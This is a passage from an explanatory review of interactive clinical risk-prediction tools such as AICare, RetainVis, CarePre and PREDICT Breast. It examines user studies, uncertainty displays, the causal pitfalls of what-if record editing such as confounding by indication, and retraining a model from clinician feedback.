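*Lessons from the Development and Deployment of an Interactive Oncological Risk Estimator* (Nipu, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dashboard for head and neck cancer where a similar confusion can arise. A doctor enters a few facts, such as age, smoking history and tumor stage, and the dashboard predicts survival and recurrence for each of the next ten years, using models built on data from 4,611 patients at three cancer centers. For one patient, it predicted a 94% chance of surviving one year and a 37% chance of surviving ten.

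It also places the patient in a low-, intermediate- or high-risk group and plots that group's survival with a shaded 95% confidence band. The band describes the group's average, and patients within a group differ. If the group's five-year survival is 70% and the band runs from 66% to 74%, a patient's own chance may lie outside those figures, though a doctor might read the band as her patient's range. The band also leaves out the possibility that patients at her hospital do better or worse than those in the data.

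Even a range that applies to the prediction can mislead readers. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need and how many will be absent. The program drew a 95% prediction interval around each forecast, a range that should contain the real number 95% of the time. Nurses and shift planners often misread these intervals, and seeing them made people less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is a reasonable response to an uncertain forecast, but less so if it comes from misreading the chart. The team drew the intervals by hand to suit the test, so the study can't show how accurate such forecasts are.

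Other formats may work better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of skin-cancer screening in which people relied on a model more appropriately when it expressed uncertainty as a frequency ("30 of 100 patients like this one"). In another study, 17 people without special expertise thought more carefully and depended less on the model when they were given information about uncertainty while predicting house prices. Staffing a ward, screening skin and pricing a house differ from judging a heart-failure score, so these results are only a rough guide to how a heart doctor would interpret one.

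### What happened when clinicians used AICare

Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with 16 people from three hospital departments, 13 in nephrology (kidney medicine) and three in obstetrics. Most were doctors, but two were nurses, two were medical students and one was an intern. Each person assessed ten real, anonymized patients from their own specialty, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same records. Nine people used AICare first and seven used it second, which reduced the effect of practice and fatigue. The team deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong.

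For each patient, participants chose one of four risk levels and rated their confidence. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it was above 50% for a patient who had the outcome or below 50% for one who did not.

| Measure | Static summary | AICare | p-value | People measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | .023 | 16 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 | 16 |
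| Correct answers | 62.5% | 72.5% | .619 | 8 |
| Seconds per patient | 113 | 118 | .774 | 12 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if AICare had no effect. At the usual .05 threshold, participants found the work easier and felt more confident, but their accuracy and speed did not clearly change.

The study by Zhu and colleagues was too small to establish their claim that accuracy with AICare was comparable to the baseline. They compared accuracy only for the eight participants at one regional hospital, who together gave 25 correct answers out of 40 without AICare and 29 out of 40 with it. Those numbers are compatible with a large improvement, no effect or some harm. The model alone was right about eight of the ten patients in that test.

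The static summary also lacked both the risk score and the interactive charts, so either one could have lowered the workload. A third group with the charts but no score would have separated their effects.

### Confidence without accuracy

More confidence is good if the clinicians had been doubting sound judgments, but they may instead have become surer of their mistakes. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

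Suppose a doctor assesses 40 patients and gets 28 right. At first she is sure about 20 patients and gets 18 of them right. She is unsure about the other 20 and gets 10 right. With a new display she is sure about all 40 and still gets 28 right. Her accuracy is the same and her average confidence is higher, but she no longer knows which patients to check again. Her confidence could instead rise only where she is right. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers would have to report confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers.

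The results by seniority are somewhat concerning. At the regional hospital, five senior clinicians improved from 14 to 20 correct answers out of 25 with AICare, while three juniors fell from 11 to nine out of 15. Across the whole study, confidence rose more among juniors (from 3.00 to 3.69) than among seniors (from 3.51 to 3.73). The juniors' drop of two answers could easily be chance. But a tool that makes the least experienced clinicians more confident without making them more accurate would be dangerous, and this study can't rule out that AICare does so.

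### How seniors and juniors checked

In screen recordings from 12 participants, the nine seniors inspected points on the risk line about three and a half times as often as the three juniors, and moved between the history and the current results about four times as often. The seniors took longer per patient with AICare than without it (132 seconds against 114), while the juniors took less time (75 against 111), but neither difference was statistically significant.

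Zhu and colleagues use the term "adversarial verification" for how senior clinicians tested the model's reasoning against the data. One chief physician described using AICare to check whether her own reasoning fitted the evidence. According to the researchers, junior clinicians used the tool to organize the case for them. The researchers worry that these users may accept the result without examining it.

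Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with five years of experience or less, but their list of participants shows that at least two of the three juniors in the recordings had more. These were probably the two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years of experience. If so, the comparison is partly between doctors and nurses, whose jobs involve different decisions. Moving a cursor over a chart is also an imperfect sign of thought, since someone can check a number by reading it without moving the cursor.

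Cheng and colleagues also observed that senior clinicians tended to read the patient's record and form a view before comparing it with the model's. Clinicians who had no clear view started with the prediction and looked for evidence to support it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that starting with the prediction may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits a conclusion one already has. They did not measure whether either order led to better decisions, and all their feedback came from clinicians who had helped design the tool.

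### How much detail to show

Designers and clinicians often disagree about how much a display should contain. RetainVis gives the user several linked views of patients, visits and codes, but Kwon and colleagues report that their medical experts found the display a burden and wanted something closer to a "conversation partner". Several AICare participants also called its main chart messy or overwhelming when it showed many test results at once, and one doctor thought the view comparing a patient with the wider population was better suited to engineers and researchers than to a busy clinic.

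Nipu and colleagues had planned to fill the screen of their head-and-neck dashboard with information about past patients. The doctors who helped design it wanted it to open with only the data-entry form, because results that appeared before anyone had described a patient could mislead. They also asked for plain numbers below the charts and a fixed path from input to result. The team compares the finished dashboard to a banking application.

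A year after the dashboard's release, eight clinicians at the three cancer centers answered a survey. They gave it 87.8 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, on which AICare scored 63.9. They liked its layout and its predictions for individual years, but wanted clearer definitions of some terms and a way to enter treatments and see whether the prediction changed. The survey measured how much they liked the dashboard, so it can't show whether anyone made better decisions. Eight responses are also too few to show how most users felt, and Nipu and colleagues don't know how many users there are because they chose not to track use.

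The dashboard can be simple because the doctor enters every fact herself. Its survival model uses only age, smoking history, cancer stage and a measure of general fitness, so there is little to trace. RetainEX may draw on hundreds of entries that other people made, any of which could be wrong. If RetainVis hid those entries to make the display easier to use, it would also hide the errors its users most need to find. Zhu and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise in which the display opens with the risk trend and its three main causes and lets the user ask for the rest.

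A conversational assistant might make checking a score easier, but it would also produce more statements to check. AICare includes a summary written by a language model. One obstetrician praised it as a "quick consult note", while a kidney specialist dismissed its advice as boilerplate. In another case, the summary listed a digestive disease although the record showed the patient had none. A doctor noticed the error because the original value was on the same screen.

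### Whether an explanation can vouch for a decision

Bernard and colleagues discuss two critiques of model explanations. Rudin (2019) objects to post-hoc explanations, such as SHAP values, which are calculated separately after a model is finished, because they can look sensible even when they misrepresent how the model works. She wants developers to use models that people can read directly where possible. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection from bias for an individual patient. They recommend thorough testing instead, on the developers' own patients and on patients from elsewhere.

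Rudin's objection applies strongly to VBridge but hardly at all to the head-and-neck dashboard, which uses a short formula. RetainEX falls between them because its contributions are exact, but it is hard to explain why its neural networks produce the weights behind them.

The argument for testing applies to all these tools, because a convincing explanation of the 70-year-old woman's score of 0.30 would look the same whether her true risk was 30% or 4%.

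Designers reasonably reply that an explanation can direct a doctor to evidence without certifying the result. Zhu and colleagues say that clinicians need reasons they can compare with a patient's history more than they need the mathematics. *Trust at every step* (Antweiler and Fuchs, 2025), which reviews 62 publications on trust in clinical decision support, separates trust, which is a feeling, from trustworthiness, which people can measure. It proposes checkpoints called "trust quality gates", for which clinicians and developers together set standards before building a model and verify them during development.

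The two sides are largely concerned with different errors. A link to the original reading can expose a faulty sensor that a hospital-wide accuracy test would never identify, but only testing on many patients can reveal that all the scores are too high. A hospital needs both. If it has to choose, it should put testing first, because a doctor has some chance of noticing a bad reading without special software.

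There is also evidence that transparency does not prevent excessive trust. Antweiler and Fuchs cite research in which transparency gave people undue trust in a model and made them worse at detecting its mistakes. In the nurse-scheduling study, participants liked the explanations that came with the program's advice, but the explanations had no significant effect on whether they accepted it. Bernard and colleagues also cite *Guided by AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), an experiment in which people explored data with AI suggestions. They over-trusted the suggestions more often when the task was hard, and transparency did not reliably correct this. Clinicians treating patients have more knowledge of their subject and more at stake than the people in that experiment. If the result carries over to them, they would be least critical of a score in the difficult cases where they most want help.

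## What-if analysis: what changes when a record is edited

A doctor can also test a score by editing the record and seeing how the score changes. Suppose the 70-year-old woman's score falls from 0.30 to 0.18 when her doctor deletes the code for ischaemic heart disease. The model evidently relies on that code, so the doctor has a good reason to check the diagnosis. An ordinary risk model does not estimate the effect of a drug, so if the doctor adds one to the record and the score rises, she can't conclude that the drug would harm her patient.

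### What the software computes

What-if analysis compares two runs of the same model. If x is the patient's record, x′ is the edited version and f is the model, the result is:

f(x′) − f(x)

In the example, the difference is 0.18 − 0.30, or −0.12. It compares the model's scores for two records. Editing the record does not change the woman or add any information about her. If the scores are well calibrated, the difference also compares two groups of past patients, one with records like hers and one with records like the edited version. Those groups may differ in ways the records do not show.

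In RetainVis, users make these changes in a window called the Patient Editor, which shows visits from left to right with each visit's codes listed below it. A user can add or delete a code, or drag a visit to another date. As Kwon and colleagues explain, adding a code changes a single 0 in the model's input to a 1. Moving a visit changes the gaps between visits. The model then recomputes the score, and the tool draws the new risks and contribution scores over the old record. Users can also edit directly in the detailed view of a patient, but they then lose the original version.

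Deleting a visit with a contribution score of zero can still raise the predicted risk, because the model recomputes everything after an edit, including the visit weights, which add up to 1. Suppose a patient has three visits, each with a weight of 1/3. Before weighting, two of them have a value of 1.5 and the third, for a sprained ankle, has a value of 0. The sum *s* is then 1.0 and the score is 0.73. If a user deletes the ankle visit and the other two share its weight, *s* rises to 1.5 and the score to 0.82.

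Jane, the fictional analyst, used the editor on the heart-failure patient whom the model had missed. She also retrained the model, so the change in that patient's score was not purely a what-if result.

### Searching for the smallest change

The same operation can run in reverse. The user picks a target, such as a score below 0.2, and the software searches for a small change to the record that reaches it. Researchers call the result a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

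λ · (f(x′) − y*)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes an edit that misses the target score, y*. The second term, d, is the distance between the two records and penalizes large edits. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the software raises it until the new score is close enough to the target. To combine changes in different units, the software divides each change by the typical spread of that variable among patients. If ages typically vary by 10 years and body mass index (BMI) by 4 points, a change of 5 years counts as much as a change of 2 points.

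The formula does not limit what the software may change. Bhattacharya and Stiglic (2023) note in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* that such an algorithm can advise patients to reduce their risk of diabetes by becoming 30 years younger. Designers therefore restrict the search to changes that are actionable, meaning that the patient could make them, and plausible, meaning that a real patient might have the resulting record. A change can meet one condition and fail the other. Changing a patient's age from 70 to 40 can produce a plausible record, but the patient cannot make that change. Losing weight is actionable, but a record showing a loss of 40 kilograms by next month is not plausible.

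Many edits may still reach the target. DiCE, a program that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan presented in 2020, returns several at once and adds a term to the formula to reward differences between them. The user can then choose among them, though the distance between records is still a poor measure of how hard a change would be for the patient.

### CarePre and treatment plans

*CarePre* (Jin, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for comparing treatments. Its model, trained on American hospital records, extends RETAIN to predict several diseases at once. A doctor can add, remove or reorder events in a record, or change the time between them. She can save each version and compare the predicted risks side by side. The team expected doctors to add alternative treatments to the end of a record and see which gave the best prediction.

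A cardiologist with more than 20 years of experience edited the record of a patient with diabetes and a high predicted risk of heart failure. The predicted risk fell when he added several treatments, including insulin and furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. It rose when he took out the furosemide, and rose further when he moved the insulin to the end of the record to imitate a delay. Jin and colleagues report that the doctor verified the predictions. But he could only compare them with what he already believed, since nobody had given or withheld the drugs to see what happened.

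A lung specialist was surprised that a model attributed much of a patient's low risk of chronic bronchitis to heparin, a blood thinner. He knew of no direct effect and wanted more evidence. The tool showed him eight similar patients who had received heparin, five of whom developed no lung disease. Similar patients who had not received it developed chronic bronchitis. He took this as confirmation, and it reminded him of published research on heparin in chronic lung disease.

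Heparin may help some of these patients, but the comparison was weak evidence that it does. The group was tiny, and doctors chose who received the drug. The similar patients also came from the same database as the model's training data, so a bias in those records could have affected both the comparison and the model.

Another CarePre chart compares the average risk of similar patients with and without each treatment and highlights statistically significant differences. Even when a difference is significant, the treated patients could have been sicker to begin with. One physician likened CarePre's comparisons to propensity score matching, a method that pairs treated and untreated patients who had similar estimated chances of receiving the treatment. CarePre looks for people whose histories resemble the current patient's, but it doesn't balance the treated and untreated people among them.

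Jin and colleagues interviewed seven physicians, who discussed the treatment edits more than any other feature. One suggested that junior doctors could use the edits to try out doses of insulin, but this isn't possible because the model's input shows only whether a patient received insulin, not the dose. The team did not test whether anyone using CarePre chose better treatments.

### Changing habits or test results

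Bhattacharya and Stiglic's dashboard predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes, using logistic regression on records from five Slovenian primary-care institutions. They limited it to factors they considered actionable, such as BMI, waist size and physical activity. The dashboard uses DiCE to search for changes that would lower a patient's risk, with limits taken from the data to prevent absurd results. It presents these changes as advice, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day.

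Each piece of advice is labelled "easy" or "difficult". A numerical change counts as easy if it is no more than 10% of the current value. A person who weighs 100 kilograms would have to lose 10 kilograms to reduce her BMI by 10%, and few people would call that easy.

The team first showed a clickable mock-up to 11 health workers. Six did not answer correctly when asked whether it let them see what would happen if a patient's blood sugar were below 6 instead of 7.5. Bhattacharya and Stiglic attributed this to the mock-up's interactive parts being hard to find, and they added icons to the working version. Another 45 health workers and 51 people with diabetes then assessed that version online and preferred displays that showed a patient's values beside those of the whole patient population.

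In the interviews, most health workers suggested actions from their own knowledge, and one found the computed advice too general to persuade a patient. Some wanted information about diet and medication, which the model did not use. The two studies show how people understood and rated the dashboard, but not whether it led to better advice.

The third tool, for pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), uses a risk model called PHORA. *Artificial Intelligence and Multi-Omics Approaches in the Precision Management of Pulmonary Hypertension*, a 2026 review, describes PHORA as a network of linked probabilities built from clinical, functional and blood-flow measures in a patient registry. PHORA's developers tested it on two other registries, one with 3,849 patients.

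Li, Morrison and colleagues (2024, abstract in *2024 Annual Congress of the Pulmonary Vascular Research Institute*) designed a what-if dashboard for PHORA with the help of 28 specialists. The specialists intended to use it to educate and motivate patients, understand the model, and identify the most appropriate treatment. One goal was to let clinicians see the potential outcomes of a decision before they make it, according to the team's poster, *“What-if” Explanations in an AI-Driven Clinical Decision-Support Tool for Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension* (Morrison, Li and colleagues, 2024).

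PHORA cannot reach that goal by itself because its inputs measure the disease and do not include treatments. A doctor could enter a longer walking distance and see a lower risk. She would still not know whether a given drug would make her patient walk farther, or whether patients who walk farther because of that drug also live longer.

A trial can measure both walking distance and clinical outcomes. In another abstract from the same congress, Meyer, Hoeper and colleagues analyze a trial that added the drug sotatercept to patients' existing treatment. After 24 weeks, the distance patients could walk in six minutes had increased by about 40 meters more with sotatercept than with a placebo. Patients taking sotatercept also had a roughly 80% to 85% lower rate of death or clinical worsening in the groups analyzed. A forecast based on that lower rate does not have to assume anything about what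 a longer walk means for a patient's prognosis.

### Tests of whether what-if tools help

Most studies of what-if tools ask clinicians what they would use them for. *It's Not Just for Trust* (Morrison, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a prototype and identified four emerging uses of explanations: exploring treatment options together, identifying and reflecting on treatment plans, communication, and health education. Such studies are useful to designers, but they don't show whether the tools would improve clinicians' decisions.

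Lee and Chew (2023) came closer to testing this in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI for Human-AI Collaborative Clinical Decision Making*. Seven therapists and ten laypeople judged how well stroke survivors performed movements, with suggestions from a model that was sometimes wrong. One kind of explanation highlighted the features of the movement that most influenced the model's suggestion. The other added counterfactuals, which showed how the movement would have to differ for the suggestion to change.

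Therapists and laypeople both relied too much on wrong suggestions, but counterfactuals reduced this overreliance by 21% compared with highlighted features alone. Wrong suggestions lowered the therapists' F1 score by 8.6 points with highlighted features and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals. For laypeople, the drops were 18.0 and 14.0 points.

This is encouraging evidence that what-if explanations can help people catch a model's mistakes, but it comes from only 17 participants, and the therapists were judging a movement they could see. Someone who adds a drug to a record cannot see what the drug would do, so the result does not apply to choosing treatments.

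### How a helpful treatment comes to look harmful

Editing the treatment in a patient's record can give a badly wrong answer even when the model's predictions are accurate. The table shows 2,000 invented patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill. Doctors treated most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
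|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Mild | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate from 30% to 20% among severe patients and from 4% to 2% among mild ones. Suppose a model's inputs include whether each patient was treated, but not how ill they were. It predicts a 9.2% risk of death for untreated patients and 16.4% for treated ones. A doctor who adds the treatment to an untreated patient's record will see the predicted risk rise by 7.2 percentage points. If she takes that rise to be the treatment's effect, she will withhold a treatment that would help.

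To find the real effect of treatment, we compare treating all 2,000 patients with treating none. If doctors treated everyone, 20% of the severe patients and 2% of the mild ones would die, which is 11% overall. If they treated no one, 17% would die. Treatment therefore lowers the average risk of death by 6 percentage points.

Statisticians call this problem confounding by indication. The reason for giving a treatment, here severe illness, also affects the outcome, so the treatment looks more harmful or less helpful than it is. Testing the model on more patients may not expose the error, because as long as doctors keep treating the same kinds of people, about 16.4% of treated patients will die, as the model predicts. The model is well calibrated for current practice but wrongly predicts what would happen if doctors treated patients differently.

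Partial information about severity may not solve the problem. Suppose the records contain a code for severe disease, but it appears for only 80% of severe patients and, by mistake, for 20% of mild ones. If these errors are random, among patients with the code, 18.9% of those treated die, compared with 17.0% of those untreated. Among patients without the code, the figures are 11.0% and 5.5%. The treatment still looks harmful in both groups. RetainEX also captures severity only roughly, because it uses diagnosis codes but no test results.

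Kwon and colleagues suggest that users could insert a visit with a series of treatments and check whether the risk falls. With their model, it might well rise. Carvedilol and bisoprolol raised the scores of patients who developed heart failure, probably because doctors prescribe these drugs to people whose hearts they are already worried about. In CIBIS-II, a 1999 trial of 2,647 people who already had heart failure, 11.8% of those on bisoprolol died, compared with 17.3% of those on placebo. The trial measured deaths rather than new diagnoses, so it doesn't show what bisoprolol would do for the 70-year-old woman, but it is a good reason not to interpret a higher score as a warning against the drug.

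A doctor also cannot trust the result of an edit just because the risk moves in the direction she expects. CarePre's predicted risk of heart failure rose when furosemide was removed from the record, which fits medical knowledge, but the size of that change could still be badly wrong.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case of this kind, which involved a condition rather than a treatment. In the 1990s, researchers compared several models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to the hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

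Another model in the project produced readable rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it that nobody had noticed.

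Adding asthma to a patient's record would have lowered the pneumonia model's predicted risk because asthma, though dangerous, brought patients better care. The constructed example has the opposite error, where a good treatment looks harmful because sicker people receive it. If a hospital had used the pneumonia model to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the care that lowered the risk for patients with asthma.

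Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable type of model to 14,199 pneumonia patients. It matched the accuracy of the best methods and graphed each factor's effect separately, so doctors could see the asthma pattern and remove it. This is a sensible safeguard against errors that contradict medical knowledge, but it helps less with errors that look plausible.

The hospital needed to know how likely each patient was to die if sent home, and more data of the same kind would not have shown this. If nearly all the patients with asthma went to intensive care, their records contain little evidence about what happens without it.

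### Patients who could not exist

Some edits produce a record unlike any in the data. In the Patient Editor, a user can delete a diagnosis of high blood pressure but leave five prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs in place. The model will still return a score, although its training data may contain no similar record.

The score can then depend on arbitrary details of the model. Suppose the past patients who took a certain drug were exactly those with a certain diagnosis, and a simple additive model needs to add 0.8 to *s* for the pair. It could assign all 0.8 to the diagnosis, all of it to the drug, or 0.4 to each. These three versions fit the past patients equally well, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. But if a doctor deletes only the diagnosis from a record with a score of 0.30, the new score is 0.16 in the first version, 0.30 in the second and 0.22 in the third.

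In real data, a few patients will usually have one code without the other. The estimate then depends on those few, who may be unusual in other ways. A tool could warn the user by showing how many past patients had records similar to the edited one. It would need a good definition of "similar", since two records can share most of their codes and differ in the one that matters.

### Edits that leave related facts unchanged

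An edit may also change too few values. If a woman loses weight, her waist will probably shrink, and her blood pressure and blood sugar may fall. A tool that changes only her BMI leaves the other values unchanged.

Suppose a logistic regression model for diabetes adds 0.08 to *s* for each point of BMI and 0.05 for each centimeter of waist. A patient with a predicted risk of 60% is considering losing 3 BMI points. Changing only her BMI in the record lowers the risk to 54%. If the weight loss also took 9 centimeters off her waist, her predicted risk would fall to 43%. Editing BMI alone would therefore understate how much losing weight lowers her predicted risk.

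The error can also go the other way. Acetaminophen lowers a fever without curing the infection behind it. If a model uses temperature to predict death from pneumonia, entering a normal temperature may lower the patient's predicted risk to that of someone who is recovering, but taking the drug would not give her that benefit. Blood sugar in the diabetes dashboard raises a similar problem, because nobody can set it directly to 5.8, and the effect on later health may depend on whether diet, exercise or medication lowered it.

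When a record covers several visits, editing an early one can also combine the start of one possible history with the end of another. If a user adds bisoprolol to the woman's first visit, her later visits stay the same. But the drug might have prevented one of those visits if it worked, or led to an extra one if it caused side effects.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) argues that advice on how to get a better result from a model should treat a change as an action in the world and work out its effects on other variables. This requires a causal model, which specifies what affects what. Such a model is hard to build for a whole medical record but may be manageable for a tool with half a dozen inputs.

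### What a treatment forecast needs

A forecast of a treatment's effect has to start from a causal question. The doctor needs to know what her patient's risk would be if she prescribed the drug and what it would be if she did not. The risk observed among patients who receive the drug can differ from this, because it describes the people doctors chose to treat. To be usable, the question must also specify who is eligible, when treatment starts, what the alternative is, and which outcome is measured over what period.

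An ordinary model estimates P(Y | A = a, X = x), the chance of outcome Y among people with record x who received treatment a. The doctor wants P(Yᵃ | X = x), the chance of that outcome if everyone with record x were given treatment a. The two are equal only under certain conditions, the most demanding of which is that people with the same x had the same underlying outlook whether or not they received the treatment. In practice, the model has to include every important reason for treatment that also affects the outcome, as measured before treatment began.

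There must also be enough similar patients who received each option, which was the difficulty with asthma. The treatment must be clearly defined too. If a single code for insulin covers many doses and schedules, the analysis can estimate, at best, the average effect of whatever doctors prescribed.

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven et al., 2020) urges developers to state which risk their model predicts. The risk under usual care, for example, differs from the risk without treatment. The pneumonia models predicted risk under usual care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needed something closer to the risk without treatment.

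*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) found only 13 papers that met its criteria and sorted their methods into two broad approaches. One estimates the treatment effect from observational records along with the rest of the model. The other takes the effect from clinical trials and adds it to a prediction model.

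A common method in the first approach gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. In the constructed example, 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild patients received treatment, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people, and each treated mild patient as 1/0.2, or 5 people. The 160 deaths among treated severe patients then count as 200, and the 4 among treated mild patients count as 20. That makes 220 deaths out of 2,000, or 11%. The same method gives 17% for no treatment. Both figures are correct, but only because the records show who was severely ill, and weighting cannot correct for a reason for treatment that nobody recorded.

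PREDICT Breast, an online tool for women who have had surgery for early breast cancer, takes the second approach. Wishart, Azzato and colleagues (2010) developed the first version from the records of 5,694 women in eastern England. It estimates a woman's chance of survival without further treatment from facts such as her age, the tumor size and the number of affected lymph nodes. It then applies the effects of treatments such as chemotherapy and hormone therapy, taken from combined analyses of randomized trials. These trials assign treatment by chance, so the treated patients are not systematically sicker than the others.

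Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of dying of breast cancer within ten years without chemotherapy, and that trials show chemotherapy cuts the death rate at any given time by a quarter. Ignoring other causes of death, her chance of survival rises from 0.80 to 0.80^0.75, or about 0.846, so her risk falls from 20% to 15.4%. If another woman's risk is 4%, chemotherapy lowers it to 3.0%. The treatment cuts the death rate by the same proportion for both women, but it lowers the first woman's risk by 4.6 percentage points and the second's by 1. Knowing the absolute reduction helps a woman and her clinician discuss whether the benefit justifies the side effects.

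These forecasts still assume that the relative effect is about the same for women of different ages and with different tumors, unless the trials are large enough to show how it varies. They also assume that the effect holds for women who are older or less healthy than those in the trials. The starting risk must be well calibrated, too. If the tool wrongly gave the first woman a starting risk of 40%, it would predict a benefit of about 8 percentage points instead of 4.6.

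A similar design might suit the diabetes dashboard. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial published in 2002 with 3,234 people at high risk of diabetes, a program of weight loss and exercise reduced new cases by 58% compared with a placebo. The dashboard could apply that effect to patients like those in the trial. It would have to explain that the program included regular coaching, because a printed suggestion to exercise might not bring the same benefit.

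Checking such forecasts is harder than checking an ordinary score, because nobody sees how each patient would have fared under the other treatment decision. Keogh and van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, propose testing forecasts on the patients who actually followed each option, weighted to represent all patients. The check depends on many of the same assumptions as the forecast. It can reveal poor calibration, but it can't prove that the developers measured every important reason for treatment.

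### Designing a safer editor

Designers should use different words and different screens for exploring a model and for forecasting a treatment's effect. "Model's score for the edited record" is an accurate description of what RetainVis computes. "Risk if treated" is not, and neither is an unlabeled arrow that points down when someone adds a drug. The meaning of the result depends on the kind of edit:

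| Edit | What the new score can show | What it cannot show without further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong code | The model's score for the corrected record | Whether that score matches the patient's real risk |
| Delete a correct code | How much the model relies on it | What would happen if the patient did not have the condition |
| Add a planned treatment | How the model scores records that include it | Whether the treatment would help |
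| Change a weight or test result | How the model responds to that value | Whether reaching that value would change the outcome |

Correcting an error is the safest reason to edit a record, but it can also remove information the model uses. If doctors often enter a code for ischaemic heart disease just to justify a test, the model may have learned that the code sometimes means only suspicion. Deleting the code because the disease was never confirmed would then also remove the evidence that a doctor suspected it.

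A general record editor should probably not offer treatment edits to clinicians at the bedside. Developers and researchers need them, because a drug that appears to raise the risk is a useful sign of confounding. A clinical screen could instead offer a short list of treatments backed by good evidence, as PREDICT Breast does, and show the source of each effect, the patients it applies to and the uncertainty around it. Doctors could then try far fewer combinations, which is a loss in a disease with few trials, but an unsupported number would not make up for the missing evidence.

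For other edits, the software could ask about related facts. If a user lowers a patient's BMI, it could prompt her to update the waist measurement, or assume a value and show that assumption. It should keep the original record visible and withhold the score when too few past patients resemble the edited one. Counterfactual searches need the same limits, because an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that lowers a score will use any unrealistic combination of values that the designers forgot to rule out.

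Designers also need to test what users conclude from the screen. They could give clinicians cases in which a treatment with proven benefits raises the model's score, and count how many decide to withhold it. If a clear label does not bring that number close to zero, they should remove the option to edit treatments from the clinical version.

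## Letting clinicians correct the model

Editing a patient's record does not change the model, so the next patient with the same history gets the same score, even if it is wrong. Steering means changing the model in response to a user's feedback. RetainVis lets users steer the model when they think it gives a code too much or too little weight. In other projects, clinicians influence a model earlier, while developers are still choosing its inputs or cleaning its training data.

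### How RetainVis retrains its model

In the Patient Editor, a user can mark contribution scores as too low or too high. The software then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = exp(−s_pos + s_neg)

Here s_pos is the sum of the contributions the user wants to raise, and s_neg is the sum of those the user wants to lower. Suppose a doctor thinks the contribution of 0.3 for high blood pressure is too low and the contribution of 0.8 for a painkiller is too high. L starts at exp(0.8 − 0.3), or about 1.65. If retraining changes the two contributions to 0.6 and 0.4, L falls to exp(0.4 − 0.6), or about 0.82.

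The software lowers L by gradient descent, a series of small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces L fastest. It adjusts only the embeddings that the model uses in its final sum, so the attention weights stay fixed. Kwon and colleagues found that 10 to 20 adjustments worked best, with a learning rate of 0.01 (the learning rate controls the size of each adjustment). They report an average retraining time of 0.015 seconds for a patient with 20 visits and five changed codes, and less than a second for 20 adjustments. Training the original model took more than three hours.

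Retraining is fast partly because it ignores almost all the data. L does not depend on whether any patient developed heart failure. It also has no minimum, because increasing s_pos always lowers it, so the correction is never complete. Forty adjustments would normally push the contributions further than twenty, and the formula provides no way to tell which result is closer to the truth.

Retraining the model for one patient can also change other patients' scores, even with fixed attention weights, because all patients share the same embedding for a given code. Suppose retraining adds 0.5 to the contribution of high blood pressure for one patient. Another patient with the same code and similar attention weights would also gain about 0.5. If his score was 0.15, it would rise to 0.23 and cross a threshold of 0.2 without anyone having looked at his record.

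### The patient the model missed

Jane, the fictional analyst, used this feature on the heart-failure patient whom the model had missed, giving a score of only 0.076. The record contained several codes that the model usually associated with heart failure, including high blood pressure and aspirin. It also showed head, leg and body injuries on May 20, painkillers at the next two visits, and two diagnoses of joint disease. Jane suspected that the injuries had obscured the signs of heart trouble.

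She deleted the injuries and the related drugs and moved the remaining events closer together towards the end of June. She then retrained the model to raise the contributions of high blood pressure, ischaemic heart disease, aspirin and bilirubin (a substance measured in blood tests). The new score was 0.600, which means the predicted odds of heart failure had risen about 18-fold.

This case is the basis for the warning about purely automatic solutions. The model missed a patient with recognized risk factors, and a clinic that relied on the score alone would have missed the patient too. But the case doesn't show that a clinician would have noticed the mistake in advance, because Jane already knew the diagnosis. She had selected only patients who developed heart failure, so every low score on her list was an error.

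A doctor in a clinic would see low scores for many people, and most would be right. In the invented example at the start, only 10 of the 865 unflagged patients went on to develop heart failure. A doctor would need some reason to pick out those 10 from the rest, many of whom might also have high blood pressure and take aspirin. If Jane had made the same changes for a patient who had similar codes and a bad fall in May but never developed heart failure, that patient's score would probably have risen too.

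Readers also cannot separate the effect of her edits from that of the retraining, because Kwon and colleagues report only two of the four scores needed.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
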